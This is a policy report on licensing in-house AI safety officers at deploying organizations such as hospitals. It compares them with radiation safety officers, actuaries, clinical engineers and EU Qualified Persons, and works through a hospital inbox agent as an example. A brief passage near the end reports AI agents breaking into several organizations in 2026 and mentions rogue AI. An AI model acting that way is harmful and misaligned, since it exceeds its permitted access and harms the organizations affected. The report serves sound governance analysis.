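# Should organizations deploying advanced AI employ a licensed in-house safety profession?

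## What the proposed role is

An AI deployment safety officer would be an employee responsible for the safety of the AI systems an organization uses. The role is modeled on older jobs, such as radiation safety officers in hospitals that use radiation and actuaries, who calculate whether an insurer can pay its future claims. Some writers on AI regulation want banks, hospitals and public agencies that use advanced AI to employ a qualified person with enough independent authority to hold a system back. The role has no settled name, and proposals differ considerably on what it would involve.

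In the full version of the role, the officer works for the deployer, meaning the organization that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public. The officer holds a credential and has authority over deployment, and some rule protects them from an employer who dislikes how they use that authority.

A role can easily have some of these features without the others. An external auditor, a person or firm that checks an organization's safety controls from outside, may have a credential and some protection but isn't on the staff. Some hospitals already employ AI executives. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports the views of one, Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare. Such an executive may have plenty of authority, but that authority depends on rank, and the job needs no licence.

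*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes an "AI Architect", the closest match to the role considered here. An Architect would have to sign off on the development and deployment of certain AI systems. Architects would register with a regulatory body, carry insurance against negligence claims, and risk losing the right to practise. Their professional duties would override their employer's wishes, as a solicitor's do in a company's legal department, and the employer could not lawfully dismiss them for carrying out those duties. NiFhaolain and colleagues contrast this with today's "ethical lead", whose guidelines a company can rewrite and whose post it can abolish.

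Protection from dismissal is not enough to make an officer independent. Independence is the freedom to judge and report without the employer controlling the result through pay, rank, dismissal or access to information. A company that would not dare dismiss its officer can still limit what the officer learns by excluding them from meetings.

### Licences, certifications and designated roles

"Credential" covers two different things, and a third often gets mixed up with them.

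A licence is legally required permission to do a job, granted by the state or a body it empowers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) gives the example of dietitians, who needed a state licence in Florida but not in New Jersey. A certification is voluntary. It shows that a person met an organization's standard, but people without one may do the same work. An employer might require a network administrator to be certified in a particular vendor's products, but the law does not. American states often use "certification" for what the Bureau counts as a licence, as with teachers. Licences are much more common. The Bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2021 annual averages* reports that 21.9% of employed Americans had a licence, while 2.2% had only a certification.

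A designated role is a post that a law or standard requires an organization to fill with a named, qualified person. For example, an employer may have to make sure that a trained first-aider is on the premises, but other people are still allowed to give first aid.

The proposal combines a designation, which requires deployers to employ a safety officer, with a licence, which restricts who may serve as one. A licence alone would not make any hospital hire an officer, but a legislature could pass the designation without the licence.

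A licence must also define the work it covers, which is awkward in software. NiFhaolain and colleagues point to Canada, where every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer" for qualified people but each regulates the work under its own provisions. Canada's umbrella body for engineering regulators has found regulating the work troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development.

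### How far the authority goes

"Authority over deployment" can mean at least four things, each a step beyond the last.

If the officer can only advise, managers make the decision. If the officer has sign-off power, a deployment can't go ahead until the officer signs, so a delay holds up the managers who want to launch. Stop authority lets the officer refuse or halt a deployment without first getting management's consent, even when the system has been running for months. The last power is to report outside the organization, for instance to a regulator, without asking permission. Reporting doesn't halt a deployment by itself, but it takes away the employer's control over who knows about a concern.

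Sign-off takes effect at launch, but AI systems keep changing afterward. NiFhaolain and colleagues try to address this by having the Architect oversee substantive changes to the system or its surroundings, though someone must still decide which changes are substantive.

Companies volunteer little about AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities filings are meant for investors, so this figure doesn't measure what companies tell regulators privately, but it gives some idea of what the public learns from them.

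### Deployers and developers

A developer is an organization that trains an AI model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, makes a similar distinction between a "provider", which develops a system or has one developed and releases it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses a system under its authority. The Act would treat a chain of clinics that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand as a provider. This report counts the chain as a deployer because who built the model matters little to the question of an in-house officer. For the same reason, a developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also a deployer here.

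Even with definitions, people can struggle to identify who deployed an AI system. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models identify the providers and deployers in AI incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

Much of the recent activity has been aimed at developers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) calls for licensing the engineers who build AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. No hospital, bank or insurer signed it. The accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026)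 reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

A careful developer can't do the deployer's safety work, though, because some harms arise only at the place of use.

Some problems come from the setting in which the AI is used. In a children's clinic, a message from a teenager's account may have been written by a parent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly identified 76% of the messages written by a parent or other stand-in. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a current one may do better. But someone has to know that clinics have this problem before anyone can test for it.

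Permissions matter as much. The deployer chooses whether the same model drafts a reply for a nurse to read or sends the reply itself. Deployers have more and more of these choices to make. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that the health-records company Epic now lets its AI agents carry out tasks in other companies' applications. The law has not kept up. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the main duty concerning misuse that the EU's AI Act places on deployers of high-risk systems is to use them as instructed, and deployers need not anticipate that someone might hijack an agent.

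Staff who rely on the system can also miss its errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Each error got past at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency, as a stomach bug. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The simulation was small, so the exact rates shouldn't carry much weight, but the result is still bad news for any hospital whose main safeguard is that a doctor reads every draft. Staff can also bypass the hospital's systems. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that anyone can open a language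 model in a browser without any formal decision to deploy it, and an officer with authority over deployments may never hear of that use.

Finally, the vendor can change the product after the deployer has tested it. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes a bank that uses someone else's model for fraud detection as "extremely vulnerable" if that model gets worse. An expert in the same study held deployers primarily responsible for one kind of failure, but complained that developers do not clearly explain what their models can do.

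### A hospital hands over its inbox

A hospital might buy an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as producing text, from a vendor that built it on another company's model. The hospital would connect the agent to its appointment book and to the portal where patients write to their doctors. The agent would answer simple messages, draft replies to the rest for a clinician, and book, move and cancel appointments. The hospital would be a deployer, not a developer, because it trained nothing itself.

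Real hospitals are already close to this. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes how Amazon's Connect Health agents let a patient book an appointment, request a refill and ask about parking in one phone call. Amazon says the agents give no clinical advice and pass urgent concerns to staff. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Whether that cut is good depends on which calls no longer reach a nurse directly, and it would be an officer's job to find out.

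*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a technical paper on making the evidence behind AI output visible, lists matters that no software specification can settle for the deployer, among them permitted uses, points of human review and the handling of uncertain answers. For the hospital's officer, the decisions would look something like this:

- Which messages may the agent answer at all? Opening hours, surely. A question about a dose is another matter.
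- What may it read? The drafting tool in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* saw patients' medications but not their clinic notes. Wider access gives the agent more context, and gives a leak more to spill.
- What may it do alone? In the Dutch hospital that Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians had to review every draft before sending it. Booking needs its own rule, since a wrongly cancelled scan can hurt someone as badly as a wrong sentence.
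- When must it hand over to a person, and is that person there at three in the morning?
- How much testing is enough? The Dutch team tried each version of its instructions to the model on at least 20 old messages per category. Six other physicians then tested the final version for three months in a dummy environment. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* also argues for isolated testing, because connecting an unfinished tool to live records puts the data at risk.
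- What must staff learn first, and how would anyone notice that they had stopped reading the drafts?
- Which vendor changes need a fresh test, and which should wait? Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*.
- Should the hospital admit AI agents that patients send to book for them? Safdar, in Bruce's article, says that health systems must either block these or build their own. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports a similar argument over which tasks outside software may perform and who controls its access.
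- What would justify switching the agent off, and who answers the messages that pile up afterwards?

The officer might set out the answers in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. If the hospital later lets the agent renew prescriptions, the old safety case no longer covers what the agent does. Choosing numbers, such as how many messages to test, is harder than it looks from the list.

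Suppose that two months after launch, a vendor update causes the agent to treat some messages about chest pain as routine. An officer with only the power to advise can only write a memo. Sign-off authority helps only if the rules count the update as a new deployment. Stop authority lets the officer switch the agent off that afternoon, if someone has noticed the problem. The right to report outside the organization becomes useful if managers switch the agent back on.

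### Four answers, four disputes

People have proposed four main answers to this question. The first is to require deployers of advanced AI to employ a licensed officer who can stop a deployment. The second is to require each deployer to name a qualified person for the job, without the state controlling who may do it. The third is to rely on external auditors and regulators, because an employee might be too compromised to do the work. The fourth is to hold the organization responsible for what its systems do and let it staff its safety work however it chooses, with no licensing.

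The choice among them depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether in-house safety roles reduce harm or mostly produce symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts the visible forms a rule requires without changing what it does. The second is whether a licence adds anything to training and a named post. The third is whether an employee can ever be independent of the employer. The fourth is whether there is enough settled knowledge to base a licensing exam on. On the fourth, Sharma, writing about engineers, reports the objection that the standards "are not there yet" and replies that professions begin with crude minimum standards and refine them over time.

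## How radiation safety officers, actuaries and clinical engineers get their authority

The proposed AI officer is modelled on older jobs in which an expert checks something dangerous and can object to it, but the laws governing those jobs differ a great deal. The radiation safety officer, probably the best-known model, needs no personal licence. The rules are stricter for the Qualified Person at a European drug manufacturer, who must sign for every batch of medicine before it goes on sale.

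### The radiation safety officer

A hospital in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from its state if the state has taken over licensing, before it can use radioactive material on patients. The licence belongs to the organization. Under the NRC's 2019 guidance for medical applicants, the application should give the legal name of the corporation or other entity that directly controls the material, and a single department cannot be the licensee. The licence also names the radiation safety officer.

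A hospital's management appoints its radiation safety officer. The main provision is 10 CFR 35.24, in the federal rules on medical uses of radioactive material (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*). The officer must agree in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection program, and the hospital must put the officer's authority and duties in writing. The NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep copies of both documents.

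Management chooses the officer, but the regulator can refuse its choice. The NRC's *License amendments* requires a hospital to obtain an amendment to its licence before it changes officers. According to the NRC's *Authorized Individuals*, candidates give their credentials to management, and the hospital applies for the amendment. If an officer leaves permanently, the hospital has 30 days to tell the NRC. A qualified stand-in can cover for up to 60 days a year without an amendment. An officer who moves to another hospital keeps their training but not their authority, which is tied to the first hospital's licence.

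There are several ways to qualify, which 10 CFR 35.50 lists:

- Certification by a professional board that the NRC recognizes. The board must require either a science degree and five years in radiation protection, or a higher degree in physics or a related subject and two years of practical training or supervised experience. Both versions end in an exam.
- 200 hours of classroom and laboratory training, a year of full-time supervised work in radiation safety, and a signed statement from a serving officer that the candidate can do the job independently.
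- Existing standing as a certified medical physicist, or as a doctor, physicist or pharmacist whom a licence already authorizes, plus experience with similar uses of radioactive material.

The second route has no exam. Even in radiation protection, where the science is old and fairly settled, people can legally qualify through a year's apprenticeship if another officer vouches for them. Whichever route they take, officers also need training in the particular uses their hospital has applied for.

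Under the third route, a doctor who treats patients with radioactive material can also be the radiation safety officer who oversees its use. The rules allow someone to seek approval for both roles on the same new licence. This is practical for a small clinic with one specialist, but it means that the person meant to provide an independent check may be overseeing their own work.

#### What the officer can stop

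The hospital must give its radiation safety officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify radiation safety problems, start or recommend corrective action, stop unsafe operations, and verify that the corrections happened. The officer's power to stop unsafe operations comes from a document that the law requires management to write.

Such documents can be very short. In *Delegation of Authority*, Richards, a vice president and chief nursing officer, appoints a physician as radiation safety officer, contingent on the NRC's approval. The physician may shut down operations where radiation safety justifies it, and may bar employees who lack the required qualifications from using radioactive material. He must tell management when staff don't cooperate, and may raise issues with the NRC at any time. The Minnesota Department of Health's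 model letter has almost the same wording, with the state regulator in place of the NRC. It also has a blank for the number of hours a week the officer will work in the role, which suggests that many officers do it part-time.

In the terms used earlier for an AI officer, this is stop authority combined with the power to report outside the organization. The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* quotes more explicit NRC guidance for manufacturers of radioactive products, under which the officer needs "independent authority" to stop operations he or she considers unsafe. The medical rule does not use the word "independent" in its list of what a hospital must provide.

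The officer also has a form of sign-off, but only over the program. According to the NRC's *Radiation protection program changes*, a hospital may revise its radiation protection program without NRC approval if the change stays within its licence and the regulations, and if both the officer and management have approved it. Either of them can therefore block a revision. Before a therapeutic dose, an authorized user, normally a physician, signs a written directive giving details such as the drug and the dosage. If a hospital organized its AI inbox agent the same way, the safety officer would approve the rules under which the agent drafts replies, and a clinician would still be responsible for the reply about a particular patient's chest pain.

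Hospitals with two or more of the higher-risk types of use must also have a radiation safety committee. Its members include the officer, an authorized user for each type of use, a representative of the nursing service, and a manager who is neither an authorized user nor the officer. Through the committee, the officer meets regularly with management. But the rule doesn't require the officer to hold a particular rank or report to a particular person. In Richards's letter, the radiation safety officer appears to report to the chief nursing officer, and another hospital could put the post several levels lower.

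#### What happens if managers ignore the officer

The rules set out no special procedure for when a manager overrules the radiation safety officer. The officer can go to the regulator, which can act against the hospital for any breach it finds.

The NRC's *2024 Materials Actions* lists the year's significant enforcement cases, which involve both hospitals and industrial users of radioactive material. Seven organizations on the list, including two cardiology practices and a county road commission, had no radiation safety officer or lacked the one their licence required. At Wyoming Cardiopulmonary Services, the named officer left, and the practice had no qualified, named replacement until the NRC amended its licence. The NRC sent all seven a notice of violation, and the list mentions no fine for any of them. It did propose penalties of $9,000 each for Alliance HealthCare Services, over two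 radioactive sources that are still missing, and Great Falls Clinic Hospital, over unsigned directives and inadequate procedures.

None of the cases on the list describes a manager overruling an officer. Managers may rarely do it, overruled officers may seldom tell the NRC, or the NRC may record the resulting breach without mentioning the preceding argument.

The NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, a proposal from July 2026, would change some of these rules but keep the exact wording of the radiation safety officer's power to stop unsafe operations. Hospitals could add doctors who use radioactive material only for diagnosis without first amending the licence, but the officer would have to verify those doctors' training. This would move some of the checking from the regulator to a person the hospital appoints. The proposal would also double the time a temporary officer can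 serve, to 120 days a year, because 60 days is often too short to recruit a permanent one, particularly in specialized or rural settings. A requirement for an AI safety officer in every small hospital would probably face the same difficulty. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank.

### The appointed actuary

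An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so it has to estimate what those claims will cost and set aside reserves to cover them. A low estimate makes this year's profits look better, and outsiders may not notice the shortfall for years. Insurance law therefore requires a qualified person to make and sign the estimate.

The Government of Canada's *Insurance Companies Act* (1991) defines an actuary as a Fellow of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, the profession's own body, which sets the exams and disciplines its members. An actuary whom the Institute expels can therefore no longer hold the post of actuary at any federally regulated insurer. Fellowship works like a licence, but only for that post. The Act doesn't stop an insurer from hiring a statistician outside the Institute to set its prices.

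The company's directors appoint the actuary and the company notifies the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal regulator. The Superintendent does not ordinarily have to approve the choice, so this control is weaker than the NRC's over radiation safety officers. However, the Parliament of Canada amended the Act so that a chief executive or chief operating officer cannot also be the company's actuary without the Superintendent's written authorization, which is temporary. A chief financial officer also needs the Superintendent's authorization, and the company's audit committee must first state that it expects the actuarial work to be independent.

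These limits address a conflict of interest that the radiation rules allow. A chief executive whose bonus depends on profits is badly placed to decide how much profit to set aside for claims. The equivalent for an AI officer would be a ban on appointing the executive who bought the system or promised the board savings from it.

Each year the actuary values the insurer's obligations to its policyholders and gives a signed opinion on whether the accounts present that valuation fairly. The actuary also meets the directors, or their audit committee, at least once a year to report on the company's financial position. The law requires directors and staff to provide the records and explanations the actuary asks for.

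The actuary cannot stop the insurer from selling a policy or paying a dividend. If something threatens the company's finances and needs correcting, the actuary must report it in writing to senior executives, with a copy to the directors. If the actuary thinks nobody is taking suitable action, the Act requires the actuary to send a copy to the Superintendent, whereas the radiation officer in Richards's letter is only "free" to contact the regulator. An actuary who stays silent to keep the peace is therefore breaking the law. The requirement also makes reporting somewhat easier, because the actuary can tell an angry chief executive that the Act leaves no choice.

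The directors can dismiss the actuary. Under the Government of Canada's provisions on vacancies, the company must then notify the regulator (the Superintendent), and the actuary must give the regulator a written account of the reasons.

Countries differ in how they give insurers' actuaries their authority. Britain dropped its appointed actuary role after the near-collapse of Equitable Life, a mutual insurer, and its regulators now approve an insurer's chief actuary before the person starts. In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states, most of which follow model rules that require the insurer's board to appoint an actuary who meets the profession's qualification standards. For property insurers, the actuary must state in an annual opinion whether the reserves are reasonable, too low or too high, unless the actuary qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. In both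 the United States and Canada, the actuary who signs the opinion may be an outside consultant, since a small insurer may have little use for a full-time actuary.

A hospital that copied this arrangement for its inbox agent would have an expert who signs a yearly statement on whether the agent is safe enough, and who must tell a regulator if the hospital ignores a serious problem. The agent would keep running in the meantime. Insurers can often tolerate that delay because problems with reserves usually develop over months or years, but an agent that treats chest pain as routine can harm a patient on its first day of use.

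### The clinical engineer

Clinical engineers look after the machines a hospital uses on patients, such as ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines. Other companies design and build them, so a clinical engineer's position is close to that of an AI deployment safety officer, who usually couldn't redesign the system either.

When a device arrives, the clinical engineer runs acceptance tests to check that it is electrically safe, performs as the manufacturer specifies and works with the hospital's other equipment. The engineer then schedules inspections and maintenance, follows up the manufacturer's recalls and safety notices, and investigates when a device may have hurt someone. A pump that delivers the wrong dose comes off the ward until it is repaired. This rarely causes a dispute because the hospital usually has a spare, but withdrawing an AI agent that handles every message to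 every clinic would be much harder.

Japan licenses clinical engineers under its Clinical Engineers Act of 1987. The Act covers people who operate, maintain and inspect life-support devices, which replace or assist breathing, circulation or metabolism. Candidates typically spend at least three years at an approved school and then sit a national exam. The health minister grants the licence and can suspend or revoke it. Only licence holders may call themselves clinical engineers.

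The 1987 act gives clinical engineers little independent power. They operate life-support devices under a doctor's direction, and for certain procedures they need the doctor's specific instructions. The licence shows that they are competent to handle the machine, but it doesn't entitle them to overrule a doctor who wants to use it. The act also doesn't give them a radiation safety officer's authority to stop work.

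Japan's licence for clinical engineers also does not create a post in every hospital. A separate rule has required hospitals since 2007 to name a person responsible for the safe management of medical devices, who oversees staff training, maintenance and the collection of safety information. Clinical engineers, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and members of several other health professions can fill this role. The licence and the role are therefore independent of each other. A designated role for AI could also be open to several professions.

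In the United States, clinical engineers generally need no licence. They can earn a voluntary credential as a Certified Clinical Engineer, and the technicians who repair equipment have a separate one. Some employers ask for these credentials. Federal law places the obligations on the hospital rather than the engineer. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must maintain its equipment to an acceptable level of safety and quality. It must also tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused. An engineer's authority to withdraw a faulty ventilator comes from hospital policy, which the hospital can change. If a manager puts the ventilator back into use, the hospital may be breaking its maintenance duties, but the law provides no specific procedure for handling the engineer's objection.

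### The Qualified Person

Among these roles, the Qualified Person in European medicine manufacturing has the strongest sign-off power. EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company that makes medicines to hold an authorization from a national regulator and to have at least one Qualified Person permanently and continuously at its disposal. As with the radiation safety officer, the organization holds the legal permission to operate, and having the required person is a condition of that permission.

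The directive's standard requirement is a university-level course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. Candidates also need at least two years' practical experience with an authorized manufacturer, including laboratory analysis and testing of medicines. A longer degree can reduce the practical experience required.

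The Qualified Person must make sure that the company made and checked each batch in line with the law and the medicine's approval. A batch from outside the EU normally needs full laboratory testing again after it arrives, unless an agreement with the exporting country covers it. The Qualified Person then certifies in a register that the batch meets the requirements. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

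A company may not release a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person certifies it. Safety officers usually have to intervene to stop something, as when a radiation safety officer halts work already under way, perhaps with a patient in the room. A Qualified Person with doubts can block the release simply by not signing, so managers who want the medicine sold have to persuade the Qualified Person.

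If the company releases the batch anyway, the regulator can suspend or revoke its manufacturing authorization, which could close the plant. EU countries must also enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person once proceedings begin against them for failing in those duties.

The role still has gaps. The directive does not require the Qualified Person to be an employee, and some work as contractors for several small firms. An owner with the right qualifications may take on the role. The company must tell the regulator when it changes its Qualified Person, in advance if the change is planned and immediately if it is unexpected, but the company chooses the replacement. A firm with several Qualified Persons might also take a doubtful batch to a more accommodating one.

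The 2001 directive still governs the role. The EU is preparing to replace it, and negotiators from the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. The European Commission's original 2023 draft kept the Qualified Person and the certification of each batch.

Under this model, the officer would have to sign off on every significant vendor update to the hospital's inbox agent before the hospital used it. If the officer's tests had included messages about chest pain, that would have caught the update that mishandled them. Medicines are easier to check than AI because each batch has an approved specification to test against and stays the same after testing if stored properly. The hospital would have to write its own specification for the agent. It would also need a contract that lets it hold back updates, which a vendor running the model on its own servers might refuse.

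### The roles side by side

The table compares the roles on the four features of the full AI officer. It leaves out general employment and whistleblower law, which may protect people in any of these roles.

| Role | On the staff? | Credential | Authority | Protection written into the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer (US) | Usually, but the rule does not require it | Training set by regulation; regulator approves the person for one facility's licence | Can stop unsafe operations; jointly approves program changes | Hospital must provide "organizational freedom"; regulator must approve a successor |
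| Appointed actuary (Canada) | Often, but may be a consultant | Fellowship of the professional body, which the law requires for this post | Signs an opinion; must go to the regulator if serious problems persist | Right to information; regulator learns of a dismissal and the reasons |
| Clinical engineer (Japan) | Usually | Personal state licence, with a national exam | Operates and maintains devices under a doctor's direction | None in the 1987 act |
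| Clinical engineer (US) | Usually, but may work for a service company | Voluntary certification | Whatever the hospital grants | None specific to the role |
| Qualified Person (EU) | Employee or contractor | Degree and experience set by law | No batch goes on sale without certification | Regulator must learn of a replacement |

"Licensed in-house profession" describes only some of these jobs. It best fits the Japanese clinical engineer, who works under a doctor's direction. It fits the Canadian actuary fairly well when the actuary is an employee, although the actuary can't halt anything. Of these roles, only the radiation safety officer and the Qualified Person can stop work or hold back a product, and neither role depends on a personal licence like a doctor's.

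These professionals get their power largely from the organization's own licence. A hospital that wants to use radioactive material must have a radiation safety officer whom the NRC accepts, and a drug company that ignores its Qualified Person risks losing permission to make medicines. American hospitals need no comparable permit to connect an AI agent to the patient inbox. Licensing AI safety officers could still leave them weaker than radiation safety officers, unless the legislature also gave hospitals something to lose by overruling them.

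## The case for a licensed officer who can stop a deployment

Outsiders usually discover that an AI system is dangerous after an organization has released it, when it may already have hurt someone. The argument for putting a licensed person inside the organization, with the power to say no beforehand, has four steps:

1. Whether a system is safe to release depends on information that only insiders have before the release.
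2. Insiders work under commercial pressure, which distorts their decisions.
3. Someone with a personal legal duty, a credential to lose and a profession behind them can resist that pressure.
4. Organizations won't reliably appoint such a person by choice, so the law should require them to.

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), although the people she wants to license are the engineers who build AI. She argues that ordinary users can't judge an AI system by looking at it, just as they can't judge a pill. Experts struggle too, and she cites doctors who made life-or-death diagnoses with models that were far less accurate than reported. She also argues that governments can't match the industry's pay for people who understand the technology, and that the experts they do hire soon fall behind.

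Facial recognition is her best example of commercial pressure. Google built a tool that could identify strangers by their faces, but decided it was too dangerous to release. That decision protected the public only until two smaller, less careful companies, Clearview AI and PimEyes, released their own tools. This is also a reason to make the requirement universal, because a company that appoints a strict officer while its competitors don't will be the only one delayed.

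Sharma suggests that engineers could resist the pressure the way doctors do. A hospital can't order a physician to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently, because the physician would be committing malpractice. An AI company would have its own reason not to give such orders, since it would probably pay for its engineers' malpractice insurance. The licence would also belong to the engineer, who could take it to another employer or start a business with it.

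The argument depends mostly on the claim that professionals can resist, which Sharma supports mainly by analogy. One of her own examples shows a professional failing to do so. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people after an engineer verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for AI, so that whoever gives a product final approval is responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

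That is a good rule for deciding who is responsible after a failure. But structural engineering already had licences, seals and a code of conduct in 1981, and they didn't prevent the collapse. Licences may still make such failures rarer, and this report later considers that question using studies of other licensed jobs.

### Whom the proposals would license

Under Sharma's proposal, nobody could build commercial AI without a licence. A federal board would define the work, set the entry requirements and discipline engineers who fell short, in the worst cases by revoking their licences. Candidates would need a degree that covered safety and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. Sharma suggests that half the board's members be people who don't practice AI engineering, to stop the profession from running the board for its own benefit. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission,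 could enforce the standards.

She wants those standards to be much more detailed than a code of ethics. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing, and she calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

People harmed by an AI system could sue the engineer for malpractice. The court would compare the engineer's work with what competent engineers customarily do, so a jury couldn't substitute its own idea of good engineering. This would also protect careful engineers. Where experts disagreed, an engineer could follow a minority view without being liable, as long as responsible experts supported it.

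Sharma would not require a licence for academic research or open-source work, because the people doing it aren't building products for the public. She leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as engineering.

In October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into several organizations, Sharma repeated the proposal in an interview with Gosier (2026), *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. Her article had mentioned rogue AI as a long-term possibility, and she "did not really expect it to be this soon." She emphasized that the proposal would let an engineer refuse an order as contrary to professional standards without having to resign. She also said that professionalization is "not a quick fix," because engineers from different companies first need to be able to meet, share information and learn from one another, which is how professions develop.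 That may be right, but it does little to help a legislature that wants a qualified officer in every large hospital next year.

The "AI Architect" that NiFhaolain and colleagues propose could be in place sooner, because at first they would require one only for government purchases. The Architect would check a system at several points while a team builds it, and would also have a role in organizations that only deploy systems. A draft of the EU's AI Act required deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, and the Architect would do that job. Architects would also be personally responsible for explaining a system's decisions accurately, so a bank that refused someone a loan couldn't just give a convenient reason.

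NiFhaolain and colleagues surveyed Ireland's 229 regulated professions to show that AI resembles work that states already regulate. They found 69 that must carry insurance against negligence claims, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. AI can affect all three. The survey doesn't show that regulating these professions made their work safer. The researchers suggest testing this for AI by comparing projects with and without an Architect. A government that began with its own purchases could run that comparison before extending the rule to private companies.

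In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) called for licensing the developers of high-risk AI systems. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that the AI principles would have the same effect as those in medicine, because AI development had nothing like medicine's duties to patients, its long-established norms or its ways of holding practitioners to account. A developer who put the public ahead of the company would often face serious personal consequences.

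The British Computer Society, the UK's chartered institute for IT, also wants the AI industry to professionalize. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a September speech by the society's deputy president, Emma Logan. She compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, but she asked for standards, ethical training and a profession of AI assurance, whose members would check whether systems are safe. The society is leading a consortium with the British government to lay the foundations for that profession. Four out of five of its members said they wanted recognized ethical training or certification, though members of a professional body probably value credentials more than most people do.

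Logan also said that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward." That describes the safety officer's job well. But people who do assurance work could just as easily be outside auditors.

### An officer who didn't build the system

Sharma and Mittelstadt would license the people who build AI. Their argument applies differently to an officer at a hospital or bank that buys AI.

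If every AI engineer needs a licence, a company can't get around one engineer's refusal by giving the job to another, because the same standards bind them both. In Sharma's example, the profession might forbid its members to release highly capable models for anyone to download, and Meta could not then force its engineers to do it. A hospital, by contrast, might have one licensed safety officer among thousands of employees, and any of several managers could tell the IT department to switch on the inbox agent. Stop authority therefore matters more than the licence at a deployer, because the officer's refusal would matter only if the law made the officer's approval a condition of deployment, just as it requires a Qualified Person to approve each batch of medicine.

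The officer would also know less about the system than its engineers do. Sharma focuses on engineers because their decisions become part of the system, and people who use it later often can't see or undo those decisions. A hospital's officer is one of those later users. The officer couldn't retrain the model behind the inbox agent and might never learn how the vendor had tested it. But the officer could learn which messages the agent gets wrong at that hospital and whether the nurses still read its drafts.

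An officer who can't inspect a model can still refuse to approve it without evidence. A vendor might give up one sale rather than hand over its test results. If professional standards required every hospital's officer to ask for the same results, the vendor would have to produce them or leave the market. This seems to be the best reason for deployers' officers to belong to a profession, though the standards could come from a regulator instead.

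A profession could also spread warnings. Sharma points out that airlines were once reluctant to share safety information, but their professional associations now encourage sharing it. If an update made the inbox agent mishandle messages about chest pain, the first officer to notice could alert every other hospital that used the product.

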